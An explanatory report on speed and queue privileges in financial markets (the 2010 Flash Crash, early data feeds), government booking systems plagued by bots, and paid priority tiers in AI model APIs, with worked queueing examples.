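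CME Group objected to the regulators' focus on this one seller. It pointed out that 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume, and that market sentiment had been poor well before the sale began. But the sale was very large compared with the buy orders waiting at mid-afternoon. Volume was a poor measure of how much the market could absorb, because much of it was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly.

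### How fast traders made the fall worse

Kirilenko and colleagues classified 16 of the 15,422 accounts that traded that day as high-frequency traders. These accounts traded far more often than any others and ended each day holding almost nothing. The economists classified another 179 accounts, which had similar habits but traded less often, as market makers. They concluded that the high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it".

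The evidence that fast traders did not cause the crash comes from their holdings. On all four days the economists studied, the 16 accounts together rarely held more than 4,000 contracts, and they managed their holdings in much the same way during the collapse as on the calm days before it. The selling pressure came from investors making lasting sales. During the 13 minutes of the fall, they sold over 80,000 contracts more than they bought, while lasting buyers took only about 50,000. The fast traders never held as many as the remaining 30,000 or so, most of which ended up with traders who switch between strategies.

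The fast traders contributed to the crash by selling before slower traders when the price was about to fall. Suppose slower market makers are bidding for only 100 more contracts at an index price of 1,000.00, and the price is about to drop. A fast trader sells them 100 contracts and immediately bids for 100 at 999.75, the next price down. If the selling continues, it buys the contracts back for a gain of $1,250, since each index point is worth $50 a contract. The slower market makers are left holding contracts that have just lost value.

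On the three days before the crash, high-frequency traders made 34% of all sales at the quoted bid but 55% of the sales that used up the last 100 contracts before the price dropped. On a calm day, this selling makes each small price change happen a few milliseconds sooner. On 6 May, the price fell a step about three times as often as on the earlier days, and each step used up bids that were already scarce.

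The trading pattern is well documented, but its contribution to the crash is harder to measure. On 6 May the fast traders' share of those last contracts was lower than usual, at 39%, because other traders were doing the same thing. Kirilenko and colleagues also argue that the practice makes market making more costly, so market makers keep too little capacity for an emergency. They could not estimate that cost because the CFTC closed its data to academics after their first results appeared. Other researchers will probably never be able to check the results.

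### Shares that sold for a cent

The crisis then moved to individual shares. Many market makers had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, and staff had to decide whether to switch them back on. They told investigators they did not know whether the prices on their screens were real, and they feared that exchanges would cancel trades. If a firm bought shares at $15 and resold them at $38, and the exchange cancelled only the purchase, the firm would have sold shares it did not own.

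Some firms quoted worse prices, and a significant number left the market. Wholesalers stopped filling most small investors' orders themselves and sent them to the exchanges, where few buyers remained. Procter & Gamble, one of America's largest companies, was down 23% and, a minute later, 36%. Berman noted that buyers across the market did not put up $25 million for its shares at the 23% discount, though the shares rose more than 25% in the next five minutes.

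Some shares sold for a cent, and others for $100,000. These trades were at stub quotes, placeholder prices far from the market. Registered market makers had to quote buying and selling prices at all times, but the rules did not require those prices to be close to the market, so a firm that did not want to trade could bid one cent. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in several falling shares, but brokers' orders went to other venues. CME Group found that shares of the consulting company Accenture traded at one cent more than two minutes after E-mini prices had begun to recover.

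More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier. Many came from small investors, including some who had left instructions to sell if a share fell to a certain level. The exchanges cancelled all these trades, but the cut-off was arbitrary. If a share had been worth $40, they cancelled a sale at $15 but not one at $17.

Berman reported that 17 fast firms accounted for 40–50% of the dollar value of shares traded that day, about their usual proportion. They traded against other traders' quotes about as often as they supplied their own. In the 15 minutes before 2:45 they began selling more aggressively than they bought, as did the market as a whole, and afterwards they traded much less. He found no support for claims that they drove prices down or that they steadied them, but said that they "did ride that wave down".

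### What specialists owed in return

Many firms stopped quoting when prices fell on 6 May. The specialists who once ran trading on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange were not supposed to do that. Each share had a single specialist, which could see waiting orders that other traders could not and could profit from its central position in trading.

In return, the specialist had to keep prices orderly. If a share last traded at $40.00 and the next bid was $36.00, the specialist was expected to bid a little under $40.00 with its own money and lower its price in small steps. It could trade for itself only when the market needed it, and it had to let public orders at the same price go first.

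The arrangement did not always work. A presidential commission on the crash of October 1987 found that some specialists bought heavily while others sold as prices fell. Specialists also abused their position, which led to the penalties that Bloomberg cited in its letter on co-location. If one customer offered shares at $40.00 and another bid $40.05, the specialist should have matched them. Some specialists instead bought at $40.00 and sold at $40.05, making $5 per 100 shares from customers who could have traded with each other.

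Electronic trading then ended the specialists' central position, which had made their duties worth accepting. Regulation NMS protected only quotes that a machine could trade against immediately, so traders no longer had to wait for a specialist. According to the SEC's 2010 concept release, the New York Stock Exchange's share of trading in its own listed companies fell from 79% in January 2005 to 25% in October 2009. In 2008 the exchange replaced specialists with designated market makers, who did not get the specialists' early view of incoming orders. They had more freedom to trade for themselves but still had duties to quote and to steady prices. The fast firms that now did much of the trading on other exchanges did not have these duties.

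### The safeguards that followed

US regulators and exchanges responded mainly by limiting what could happen to prices, whoever was trading.

| Safeguard | What it requires | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses in single shares (June 2010) | Trading stops for five minutes after a 10% move within five minutes | A slide that continues while traders check their data |
| Ban on stub quotes (December 2010) | Market makers must quote within 8% of the best price in large companies' shares, and within wider limits in others | Trades against placeholder quotes |
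| Market access rule (2011) | Brokers must check every order before it reaches an exchange | Orders that are mistaken or exceed a firm's limits |
| Price bands (from 2013) | No trades more than 5% from the average price of the last five minutes, for most large shares | Trades at absurd prices |

Price bands replaced the simple pauses. If the best quotes stay stuck at the edge of a band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. The bands would have prevented Accenture's one-cent trades, but they cannot make anyone buy. On 24 August 2015 they triggered 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds, according to SEC staff research, and some market makers struggled to price funds that held halted shares.

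The market access rule took away a speed privilege. Only members may send orders to an exchange, so other fast firms used a broker's membership. Some brokers let them send orders unchecked, because checks add microseconds of delay. If a firm could not pay for a mistaken order, its broker had to, and the loss could spread if the broker failed. The SEC proposed the rule in January 2010, before the crash. It would not have stopped the E-mini sale, which the fund company intended and which took place on a futures exchange the rule did not cover.

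A software failure at Knight Capital, one of America's largest market makers, showed on 1 August 2012 why the checks matter. The firm had installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, the new orders set off an old program that could no longer detect when it had bought or sold enough, so it kept sending orders. Staff then removed the new software from the other seven servers, which made all eight run the old program.

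While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. It lost over $460 million, and outside investors had to rescue it. The SEC found that automatic emails had warned of an error before the market opened, and that Knight had no control that compared its total position with its capital limits. It fined Knight $12 million in 2013, in the first case under the market access rule. A rule that leaves the checks to brokers works only if they build them properly, and a person may notice a fault too late.

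### Would duties drive traders away?

Trading pauses and price bands limit the damage after buyers have left. A joint committee of experts advising the SEC and the CFTC thought these measures insufficient because of "the absence of present incentives for market participants to provide liquidity", The Trade reported. The committee's recommendations, which Themis Trading lists, included price bands and a minimum standard for market makers' quotes.

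Hudson River Trading and Bloomberg had already opposed trading duties for co-located firms. The usual objection to such duties is that firms will quote less if quoting brings obligations. Suppose a duty forces a market maker to buy 10,000 shares at $40 just before the price falls 5%, a loss of $20,000. If it earns a cent per share on ordinary days, it needs to trade 2 million shares to recover the loss. That may take an hour in a heavily traded stock and a year in a thinly traded one, so the same duty could be trivial for market makers in one stock and drive them away from another.

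Kirilenko and colleagues give the objection some support. They argue that even a small cost of staying in the market leads market makers to hold too little to absorb a sudden sale, and an unpaid duty adds to that cost. They also oppose taxes and fees on fast trading, because firms would pass the cost on and the least sophisticated investors would bear most of it. They favour short pauses, followed by an auction that matches everyone's orders at once.

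The objection is much weaker when a firm must accept a duty to receive a particular privilege. A firm that finds the duty too burdensome can give up the privilege and trade on the same terms as everyone else, and the exchange can offer the privilege to another firm. A duty attached only to the title of market maker is easier to avoid, since a fast firm can drop the title and keep its speed.

A duty must also be specific. The stub quotes of 2010 met the duty to quote but were useless to investors. A duty to keep quoting small amounts would not have closed the 30,000-contract gap in the E-mini, which was more than seven times what the fast traders usually held. In that market, the five-second pause probably did more good than a modest duty would have, and it required no capital from the market makers.

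### Whether AI traders would all sell at once

The trading programs of 2010 came from many firms, yet enough of them stopped trading or sold at the same time to leave the market with too few buyers. AI agents built on the same few models might behave even more alike. Economists at the European Stability Mechanism, the eurozone's rescue fund, warned in July 2025 that small investors' use of AI could encourage herding, according to Paperjam's *How GenAI could trigger the next financial crisis* (2025). *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes a possible sequence in which some agents buy, other traders follow the rising price, and news reports of a "trending" asset attract more buyers.

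When many people adopt the same algorithm, decisions can get worse overall even if the algorithm is more accurate for each of them alone, according to a result by Kleinberg and Raghavan cited in *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites a 2026 European Central Bank discussion paper by Cartea and colleagues, which describes the question of which trading rules would suit markets full of AI agents as important but hardly studied.

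*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), an ECB research bulletin, reports a simulation of AI investors who must decide whether to withdraw money from a fund. A very weak fund fails whatever they do and a very strong one survives even if everyone leaves, but otherwise the fund's survival depends on how many withdraw. Programs that learned by trial and error coordinated closely but were prone to extreme runs, in which they withdrew together. Language models were less prone to runs, but behaved differently from one another and were hard to predict. The bulletin concludes that the type of AI is itself a source of instability.

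Other experiments also produced mixed results. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes Federal Reserve experiments in which language-model agents herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information. In another study it covers, models copied analysts' ratings when these appeared in their input. In a third, agents with similar prompts traded similarly. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that AI traders share human habits, such as expecting recent price trends to continue, and that prompts could reduce or worsen price bubbles.

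All these results come from laboratories and simulations. Economists have had measures of herding among investors for decades, but the survey found no study that applied one to AI agents trading in live markets. Such a study would need data on which model made each decision, but trading records like those from 2010 identify only the account.

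## Government systems: early data feeds and appointment queues

Most government systems offer their users no alternative, whereas an investor who dislikes one exchange's terms can usually trade on another. American companies must send their disclosures to the SEC, and learner drivers in Great Britain must take their test with the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA). If either agency serves some people sooner than others, those who wait longer cannot switch to a different one.

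### Company filings that subscribers read first

American companies must tell investors about events such as mergers and directors' share purchases by filing documents on EDGAR, the SEC's filing system. In 2014 each filing went to three places: a direct feed that a contractor sent to about forty subscribers, an SEC file server, and the SEC's public website. Jackson, Jiang and Mitts (2014), in *How Quickly Do Markets Learn?*, found that the website was usually last, by anything from a few seconds to several minutes, although the SEC at first said that subscribers and the public received filings at the same time.

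The feed's lead over the SEC website seems to have been an accident. The SEC needed time to prepare each document for the website, and delays grew when many companies filed at once, especially around 4 p.m., when markets close. In *Trading Against the Random Expiration of Private Information*, Jiang, Jackson and colleagues (2019) saw no evidence that the SEC or the contractor had acted opportunistically. The contractor charged about $1,500 a month for the feed, and an SEC spokesperson told Fortune (2014) that the agency received none of the money. Skilled users could get the documents just as early from the file server for free, but they had to watch the right company's folder at the right moment, and companies filed about 95% of the documents in the main sample on no fixed schedule.

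*Run EDGAR Run* (Rogers, Skinner and Zechman, 2017) studied the forms on which directors, senior managers and large shareholders report trades in their own company's shares. For 57% of insider purchases, at least one feed subscriber received the form before it appeared on the public website, according to the finance magazine CFO. Chicago Booth Review's *How high-frequency traders get an edge* puts the average lead at 10 seconds. If subscribers had a lead, prices, trading volume and spreads began to move about 30 seconds before the form became public. If they had none, most of the reaction came when the form was posted. This difference is good evidence that someone was trading on the feed.

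Jackson and colleagues estimated the value of the lead by tracking filings of every kind from 25 June to 15 October 2014. Traders with early access could gain six to nine basis points for every 100 seconds, or $60 to $90 on $100,000 of shares. The potential gain was much larger for 576 filings, about seven a day, which moved the price by more than 2% before the next day's close. That would be worth over $2,000 on the same sum. For most filings, however, nobody traded during the lead, usually because few people traded the shares or the lead was too short. Only 3,394 of 42,619 filings had any trades in that time.

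Prices also adjusted more slowly than people tend to expect of high-speed trading. They hardly moved in the first 100 seconds and took five or six minutes to absorb half of the news. Jackson and colleagues think early readers spread their trades over the head start they expected to have, as brokers do with large orders. In support of this, the later paper found that at hours when long delays were common, early readers waited longer to start trading and then traded more gradually.

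Anyone who sold shares to an early reader of good news missed the rise that followed. People who bought after the news reached the website could also lose money, because they did not know the news was old. When the gap between early access and public release was longer than 100 seconds, 20–30% of the price movement after release reversed within four days, so someone who bought at the top of a $1 rise lost 20 to 30 cents a share. There was no such reversal after shorter gaps.

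The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the problem in October 2014. *More on “EDGAR Dissemination”* (2014), a post on a site for corporate lawyers, reports that the average gap fell from 35 seconds the day before the article to about 2.5 seconds two days after it. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2014) published, two senators asked the SEC to eliminate the disparity. The publicity also increased demand for the free file server, which for the first time began refusing Jackson and colleagues' requests because all 50 of its connections were in use.

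The SEC then reversed the order, so that filings now reach the public website before subscribers receive them. It kept the paid feed, and the SEC's *EDGAR Public Dissemination Service (PDS) System* (2015) lists what subscribers still get, including archives, retransmission of files that fail to arrive and a backup server. Firms that need every filing can still pay for reliable delivery, but no longer for earlier access. Any program may also download filings free, at up to ten requests a second.

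### The Michigan survey

The news and data company Thomson Reuters deliberately sold early access to the University of Michigan's Index of Consumer Sentiment, a telephone survey that can move share prices. From 2007 it paid the university more than $1 million for the right to distribute the index. On release days, about a dozen high-speed trading firms, each paying over $6,000 a month, received the index at 9:54:58 in a format computers could read. Other Thomson Reuters customers and listeners to a conference call got it at 9:55:00, when rival news services also picked it up. The university published the figures on its website at 10:00. Thomson Reuters suspended the two-second lead in July 2013 under pressure from New York's attorney general, who called such practices "Insider Trading 2.0".

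In *Early peek advantage?*, Hu, Pan and Wang (2017) examined trading in E-mini futures on 54 release days. In the first second of the two-second early-access window, traders exchanged 2,855 contracts on average, against 87 in an ordinary second. Bad news cut the price by 10.4 basis points, or about $57 on a contract worth $55,000, and 89% of that fall came within 200 milliseconds. By 9:55:00 the price had settled, so an investor who traded then got a price that already reflected the news. Hu and colleagues conclude that the losers traded inside the window and were mostly other fast traders.

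After the suspension, the price kept drifting for several seconds after release. Hu and colleagues argue that the early tier had therefore made the market more efficient, because the fast firms competed with one another before anyone else received the data. They compare this with two business surveys that they treat as having no early release, where prices drifted throughout. *Information-Dissemination Law* (Haeberle and Henderson, 2016) cites press reports that the institute behind those surveys also sold early access to a high-speed service. If that is right, the surveys are a weaker comparison.

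The claim that ordinary investors lost nothing also depends on their knowing about the window and not trading during it. Fast traders knew from Thomson Reuters's marketing, but Hu and colleagues themselves write that the arrangement came to light only through front-page articles in 2013. *Tiered Information Disclosure* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) found that traders in individual Nasdaq shares who accepted other people's quotes during the two seconds made substantial profits. As with sniping, those profits may have widened the spread for everyone, though the cost per investor would be small because the window opened for only two seconds on a few days a month.

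The law professors Haeberle and Henderson object to the ban itself. The fastest trader will beat everyone else in the first second after publication, just as in the second before it. In their view, New York's action only moved the danger to a time when ordinary investors believed it was safe to trade, and took away money that paid for the survey. They recommend warning the market before important news or confining releases to fixed times, such as the first minute of an hour, so that people with no urgent reason to trade could wait.

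### Whether public bodies owe more

Since 2000 the SEC's Regulation FD has required companies to release important information to all investors at once. The SEC was letting subscribers see filings early while forbidding companies to favour some investors in the same way. Regulation FD does not bind universities or survey firms, and Haeberle and Henderson argue that the University of Michigan could lawfully have traded on its own index before publishing it.

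There is reason to expect more of the SEC than of the University of Michigan because the two get their information differently. Both are public institutions, so public ownership cannot be the whole reason. No one is required to run a consumer survey, and selling the right to release the results early earned the university about $1.4 million a year, according to Haeberle and Henderson. Companies file with the SEC because the law requires them to inform investors in general. Giving forty subscribers early access defeats that purpose, and the agency earned no money from it that might have excused it.

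The two cases also differed in how easily people could protect themselves. An investor who knew about the Michigan window could avoid trading at 9:54:58. Nobody could avoid the EDGAR gaps, which could occur at any moment of the trading day and affect any company's shares. A stricter duty therefore seems justified for an agency that compels disclosure and is the main source of the information. As Haeberle and Henderson say, equal timing will not make small investors as fast as trading firms, but an agency that releases information to everyone at once can also announce the release times in advance.

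### Bots and driving tests

Only one person can use each driving test slot, whereas many people can read the same document. Learners in Great Britain waited an average of 22 weeks for a driving test in September 2025, up from about five weeks before the pandemic, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into car driving test waiting times* (2025). The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency opens bookings 24 weeks ahead, and 70% of its test centres were at that limit.

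Resellers used bots to book driving test slots as they became available, sometimes with the licence details of learners or instructors, and then sold them on. Learners reported paying up to £500 for a test with an official weekday fee of £62, a markup of up to £438. About 31% of those who answered a DVSA survey had used a third party. DVSA has not raised the fee since 2009 and loses £24 on each test, which costs it about £86 to provide.

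DVSA estimates that the pandemic prevented 1.1 million driving tests, and more people have been passing the theory test since. Its examiner workforce grew by only 83 between February 2021 and September 2025, although it wants 400 more. Bots made the resulting shortage worse. Web traffic to the booking system, which is almost 18 years old, rose fivefold in a year, and the system sometimes became unstable. Some learners began to book before they were ready, or at centres they did not intend to use, so that they would have a booking to change later. Anti-bot software worked at first and then struggled with the extra traffic.

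Other governments have had similar trouble. In March 2025 the US embassy in India cancelled about 2,000 visa appointments that it said bots had made. In *The AI in the line*, Isaacs (2026) reports that Canada's *Globe and Mail* tried an AI-built booking tool in 2026 and found it remarkably easy to get a high-demand reservation as soon as one opened. The experiment shows that a person can now get such a tool by describing the task to an AI instead of programming it, though Keiwan Wind of McMaster University, whom Isaacs interviewed, does not think it shows that such tools are common.

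Wind adds that first come, first served was never very fair. It already favoured people with fast internet, flexible hours and the ability to sit at a screen when bookings opened. An agent could in principle help a night-shift nurse who had always missed the opening. But others may then feel obliged to get an agent too, and, as with the concert tickets, this would not increase the number of campsites.

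### Comparing the remedies

Suppose 400 families and one reseller want the same 100 campsites. Under first come, first served, a fast enough bot with enough accounts could take all 100. If the park holds a lottery and the reseller enters 400 invented names, the reseller can expect to win 50 sites, and each family's chance falls from one in four to one in eight. If the park verifies identities and allows one entry each, the reseller has the same chance as any family. The table compares the main remedies.

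| Remedy | Does a faster program still help? | Do extra accounts still help? | Cost to genuine users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting and blocking bots | Yes, if it passes for a person | Yes | Some people fail the check |
| One booking per verified person | Yes | Only with borrowed identities | People who rely on a helper may struggle |
| Ban on resale | Yes, for one's own booking | Hardly, if nobody can sell the extra slots | People cannot pass on slots they cannot use |
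| Lottery | No | Yes | Nobody can count on a date |
| Lottery with one entry per verified person | No | Only with borrowed identities | Both uncertainty and identity checks |

The US lottery for H-1B visas, which let employers hire skilled foreign workers, shows how much the number of entries per person matters. Several employers could each register the same worker, and each registration had a separate chance of being drawn. In the 2023 lottery, 408,891 of the 758,994 eligible registrations were for workers with more than one. US Citizenship and Immigration Services then began drawing workers instead of registrations, using passport details to identify them. Most of the extra registrations had evidently been attempts to improve the odds, since eligible registrations fell to 470,342 in 2024 while the number of different workers barely changed, at about 442,000.

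A plain lottery ignores need. About 30% of the learners who answered DVSA's survey needed to drive for their job, and a visa applicant may need to attend a funeral. Wind suggests weighting the draw by earlier failed attempts, accessibility needs and, in some cases, distance from the resource, so that local people keep a share of their own campsites. The US National Park Service does something similar for private boat trips through the Grand Canyon, giving better odds to applicants who have not been on the river recently. But each extra factor requires proof and gives people another reason to cheat.

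Britain kept first come, first served for driving tests, but tied bookings to the learner's identity and banned intermediaries. Under the old rules, learners or their instructors could change a booking up to six times and move it anywhere, which made slots easy to trade. Since 31 March 2026 the limit has been two changes. Since 12 May only the learner may book or manage the test, and since 9 June they can move it only to the three nearest centres or back to the original one. DVSA's *End of the road for unofficial driving test booking services* (2026) states that booking for someone else is now against the law, while changing or swapping someone else's test breaches the terms of the service.

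The rules also restrict people who were never touts. Driving instructors can no longer book for their pupils, and DVSA's *Next steps for changes to the driving test booking service* acknowledges that reasonable professionals disagree with the decision. A friend or support worker may help only while the learner is present. The guidance *Changes to driving test booking rules in 2026* bars learners from using unofficial services that scan for available appointments, and DVSA can cancel the booking of anyone who does. The guidance does not mention AI agents. A company's agent that watches for cancellations looks much like a banned scanning service, but it is less clear how the rule applies to a program that a learner runs at home to fill in the form.

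Jervis reports in *Driving test wait times finally dip below 20 weeks* that the average wait had dropped below 20 weeks by October 2026. The ban does not deserve all the credit, because DVSA also conducted roughly 2.16 million tests over the year, compared with 1.84 million in the year to March 2025. DVSA measures the wait to the first week in which at least 10% of slots are still free, so driving out resellers who hoard slots could shorten the official wait without any extra tests.

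### What the ticket law bans

The closest American law is the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016, which covers concerts, sport and similar events at venues that hold more than 200 people. It forbids bypassing the technical controls that a ticket seller uses to enforce purchase limits or the order of sale, but it does not forbid buying tickets with software. It also forbids reselling tickets obtained by bypassing those controls if the reseller took part or should have known.

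A fan whose agent buys two tickets through the ordinary page of a site with a four-ticket limit has not broken this law, but a reseller who buys 200 by disguising 50 accounts as 50 people has. It is less clear whether an agent may solve a puzzle meant to keep programs out. That may depend on whether the puzzle helps enforce the ticket limit or the queue. The British driving-test rule is stricter, because it forbids even an instructor to book one test for one pupil.

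Wind's ethical view is closer to the American law. He thinks the important questions are whom an agent acts for and how much one person or organisation is acquiring, and that detecting a bot answers neither. The answers are hard to prove afterwards. The Federal Trade Commission brought its first cases under the BOTS Act only in January 2021, against three New York ticket brokers. The penalties came to more than $31 million, but the brokers had to pay only $3.7 million because they could not afford the full amount.

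DVSA has an easier task than concert venues because each booking carries a licence number and examiners can check who turns up, which few venues do. The BOTS Act covers only event tickets, so an American agency whose campsites or appointments attract bots has to rely on other laws and its own terms of use.

### Official channels for agents

Some governments have begun to build interfaces for agents. Several use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting AI models to outside data and tools. The US Census Bureau has released an MCP server for its statistics, and in January 2026 the US Government Publishing Office opened one for official documents such as laws and congressional reports. France's open-data site, data.gouv.fr, and India's statistics ministry have also released MCP servers.

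These servers supply information that is public and free. The Census Bureau requires a free key, which identifies the user, while the French server needs none. An agent can look up a figure through them but cannot apply for a passport or a benefit. The access privilege is mild because a person without an agent can find the same figures on a website, though more slowly.

Since September 2025, Diia.AI, an AI agent on the Ukrainian government's services portal, has been able to issue an income certificate in response to a typed request. The government controls both the agent and the service, so it knows who is asking and what the software may do. A citizen's own agent is harder for a government to accept, because officials must be sure that the citizen authorised it and someone must answer for its mistakes.

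In *Agents for the few, queues for the many*, Jordan argues that governments should solve that problem rather than ban outside agents. People with money already avoid queues. Brazil's middle class hires *despachantes* to deal with officials, and accountants commonly log in to tax portals with their clients' passwords. If agents have to work in the same legal grey area, high costs and legal risks will lead their makers to charge high prices. Wealthier people will then have software that handles their permits, while everyone else waits.

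Jordan's remedy is an "Agent Power of Attorney", which would let a citizen authorise an agent on an approved list to sign for specified services. Governments would pay the agents' makers a fixed fee for each successful application, which would give these companies a reason to serve people with difficult cases and little money. The proposal is modelled on open banking, under which many countries let authorised companies manage customers' accounts with the customers' permission. A free public agent would compete with the private ones from the start, because companies that had captured the market would resist one later.

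Jordan accepts that the list could fail. If approval is slow, wealthier people will buy better agents that are not on the list, and if approval is lax, fraudsters will get the power to sign for others. Jordan's example of the public option's vulnerability is Direct File, the free tax-filing service that the US tax authority launched in 2024 after years of opposition from tax-preparation firms. The authority did not offer it for the 2026 filing season.

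The case for agents is strongest for benefits that everyone who qualifies can have. If an agent helps a person who struggles with forms to claim a disability payment, no other claimant loses an entitlement. But claims still compete for staff time. An office that can process 1,000 claims a week but receives 1,500 will be 5,000 claims behind after ten weeks, and people who applied on paper will wait with everyone else. Offices that open a channel for agents therefore need more capacity, or a rule that claims are handled in order of date or need, regardless of how they arrive.

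The case for such a channel is much weaker for driving tests and campsites. Faster booking would only change who gets the slot, unless the agency allocated slots by lottery or need. In a lottery, an agent could enter people who cannot use the website without giving them better odds than other entrants.

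## Paying for priority in AI services

AI companies sell places at the front of the queue, which government offices seldom do. Their computers can handle only so many requests at once, so at busy times some requests have to wait. Most software built on an AI model, including most agents, reaches the model through the company's API. The developer pays by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word, and can choose for each request whether to pay more for a faster response or less for a slower one.

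### What the tiers cost

Standard requests cost the full price and usually get an answer within seconds or minutes. Batch requests cost half as much and can take up to a day. A fast tier, which Google calls Priority, costs up to twice the standard price. The table gives dollar prices per million tokens from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Anthropic's *Pricing* and Google's price list. The first figure is for text the customer sends, and the second is for text the model writes.

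| Model | Batch | Standard | Fast or Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | $4 / $20 | $8 / $40 | $16 / $80 |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | $4 / $20 | $8 / $40 | $16 / $80 |
| Google, Gemini 3.7 Flash (until the end of 2026) | $0.375 / $1.875 | $0.75 / $3.75 | $1.35 / $6.75 |

A task that sends 50,000 tokens to GPT-6.2 Astra and gets 15,000 back costs $1 at the standard price, 50 cents with batch processing and $2 in the fast tier. OpenAI also sells an Ultrafast tier, where the same task costs $3 now and will cost $6 from March 2027.

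Fast tiers sell different things. Anthropic's produces up to 2.5 times as many tokens a second. A chip can write each answer faster if it works on fewer at once, so part of the higher price probably pays for extra hardware. Google more plainly sells a place in the queue. According to Google's *Priority inference*, Priority requests go ahead of standard ones and of Flex, a half-price tier that aims to answer within 15 minutes. When its computers are overloaded, Google may drop Flex requests but not Priority ones. By default, a customer may send only 30% as much Priority traffic as standard traffic. If congestion pushes a customer over the limit, Google handles the excess at standard speed and price. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* promises 99.9% availability for the fast tier, but OpenAI may move traffic to the standard tier if a customer's use of the fast one rises too quickly.

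Anthropic has stopped selling priority access. Its *Service tiers* describes a Priority Tier whose requests go ahead of all others, but only organisations with an existing commitment can still use it, and it does not cover the company's newest models.

Large businesses can also buy capacity in advance. Under OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers*, a company might reserve $2 of use per minute, which remains available at peak times. If it uses $2.75 in one minute, it pays the ordinary price for the extra 75 cents. Quartz (2026) reports that another OpenAI programme, Guaranteed Capacity, lets businesses reserve computing capacity for up to three years, with larger discounts for longer commitments.

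Other customers face rate limits, which cap how much they may send in a given time. Anthropic has three standard levels, Start, Build and Scale, and negotiates higher limits. Google opened Priority only to projects in its second and third paid tiers, according to its *New ways to balance cost and reliability in the Gemini API*. A new customer may therefore be unable to buy priority even at the published price. The SEC would probably have asked a stock exchange to justify such a restriction.

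Google suggests Priority for customer-service chatbots, fraud detection and sorting urgent support tickets, though customers may buy it for other uses. Judging by these suggestions, people often need fast responses more than machines do, whereas on a stock exchange machines benefit more from speed. A person waiting for a chatbot notices a ten-second delay, while an agent that summarises documents overnight can use the batch tier.

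### Where the waiting goes

Suppose requests arrive at random at a single server that is busy 90% of the time. Each request takes one second on average, with many short ones and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). In the standard model of such a queue, an average of 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 9 requests are already in the system when a new one arrives, including the one in progress. If the server takes requests in order of arrival, the new one waits 9 seconds on average.

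Now suppose a third of the requests, which make up 30 of the 90 points of load, get priority. They go ahead of the others but do not interrupt the request in progress. The server is busy 90% of the time, and under this distribution the request in progress will take another second on average, so a priority request first waits an average of 0.9 seconds. It then waits for the priority requests already in the queue. These arrive at a rate of 0.3 a second, so if each waits *P* seconds on average, the queue holds an average of 0.3 × *P* of them, and each takes an average of one second to process.

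*P* = 0.9 + 0.3*P*, so *P* = 0.9 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.3 seconds

An ordinary request waits for the same 0.9 seconds, for the requests of both kinds ahead of it, and for any priority requests that arrive while it is waiting. If *R* is its wait, then

*R* = 0.9 + 0.3*P* + 0.6*R* + 0.3*R*, so *R* ≈ 12.9 seconds

Of every three requests, the one with priority waits 1.3 seconds and the other two wait 12.9 seconds each. The total is about 27 seconds, the same as when requests are served in order of arrival. Priority shortens one customer's wait by 7.7 seconds and makes the other two wait 3.9 seconds longer each.

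Priority shifts waiting time from priority requests to the others, and how much it shifts depends heavily on how busy the server is. In each row below, a third of the requests have priority.

| Server busy | Everyone in turn | With priority | Without priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 s | 0.6 s | 1.2 s |
| 90% | 9.0 s | 1.3 s | 12.9 s |
| 95% | 19.0 s | 1.4 s | 27.8 s |

Delays add up for an agent that makes 100 requests, each depending on the answer to the last. At 90% load, it would wait 15 minutes in total if everyone took turns, about two minutes if it had priority, and 21 minutes if others had priority and it did not.

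Each purchase of priority also gives other customers more reason to buy it. Buying priority cuts a customer's wait from 9 seconds to 0.9 if nobody else has it, and from 90 seconds to 9 if everybody else does. Once everyone has paid, they all wait as long as before, as with the stock traders who all bought faster connections. A limit on each customer's priority traffic, such as Google's, slows this, although customers who use little of their standard allowance could still send mostly priority requests.

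### When priority does more than move the wait

Total waiting time stays the same only if the server's capacity does. If the fees pay for a faster server, the customers without priority can gain too. With a server 10% faster, they would wait 5.6 seconds, compared with 9 before anyone had priority. A server 3.6% faster would be enough to keep their wait at 9 seconds. If the third of customers with priority pay double, the company's income rises by a third. If its income had previously just covered the cost of computing, and that cost rises in line with speed, the extra income would be about nine times the cost of the 3.6% increase in speed.

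Priority can also be worthwhile when some customers are in more of a hurry than others. Suppose a second's delay costs the urgent customer 1 cent and each of the other two a tenth of a cent. Priority saves the urgent customer 7.7 cents and costs the others about 0.4 cents each. A fee of 1 cent would let the company give the other two a discount of half a cent each, leaving all three better off. The half price for Flex and batch requests is a discount of this kind, but it goes to customers who agree to wait much longer. Customers in the standard tier get nothing when priority requests overtake them. Willingness to pay is also an imperfect guide to urgency, because a wealthy company may pay for speed it hardly needs.

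An exchange compensates waiting participants more directly than an AI company does. When an impatient trader pays the spread to skip the queue, as Aldridge describes it, part of that payment goes to someone who was already waiting to trade, whereas an AI company keeps everything its customers pay for priority.

Batch discounts can reduce waiting for everyone by moving work to quieter hours. If a ninth of the requests in the example moved to the night, the server would be 80% busy in the daytime instead of 90%, and the average daytime wait would fall from 9 seconds to 4. Serving short requests first also helps. If a one-second question and a ten-minute agent task arrive together, the question waits ten minutes if the task goes first, while the task waits one second if the question goes first. People's questions are often shorter than agents' tasks, so request length alone is a reason to favour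 people at busy times.

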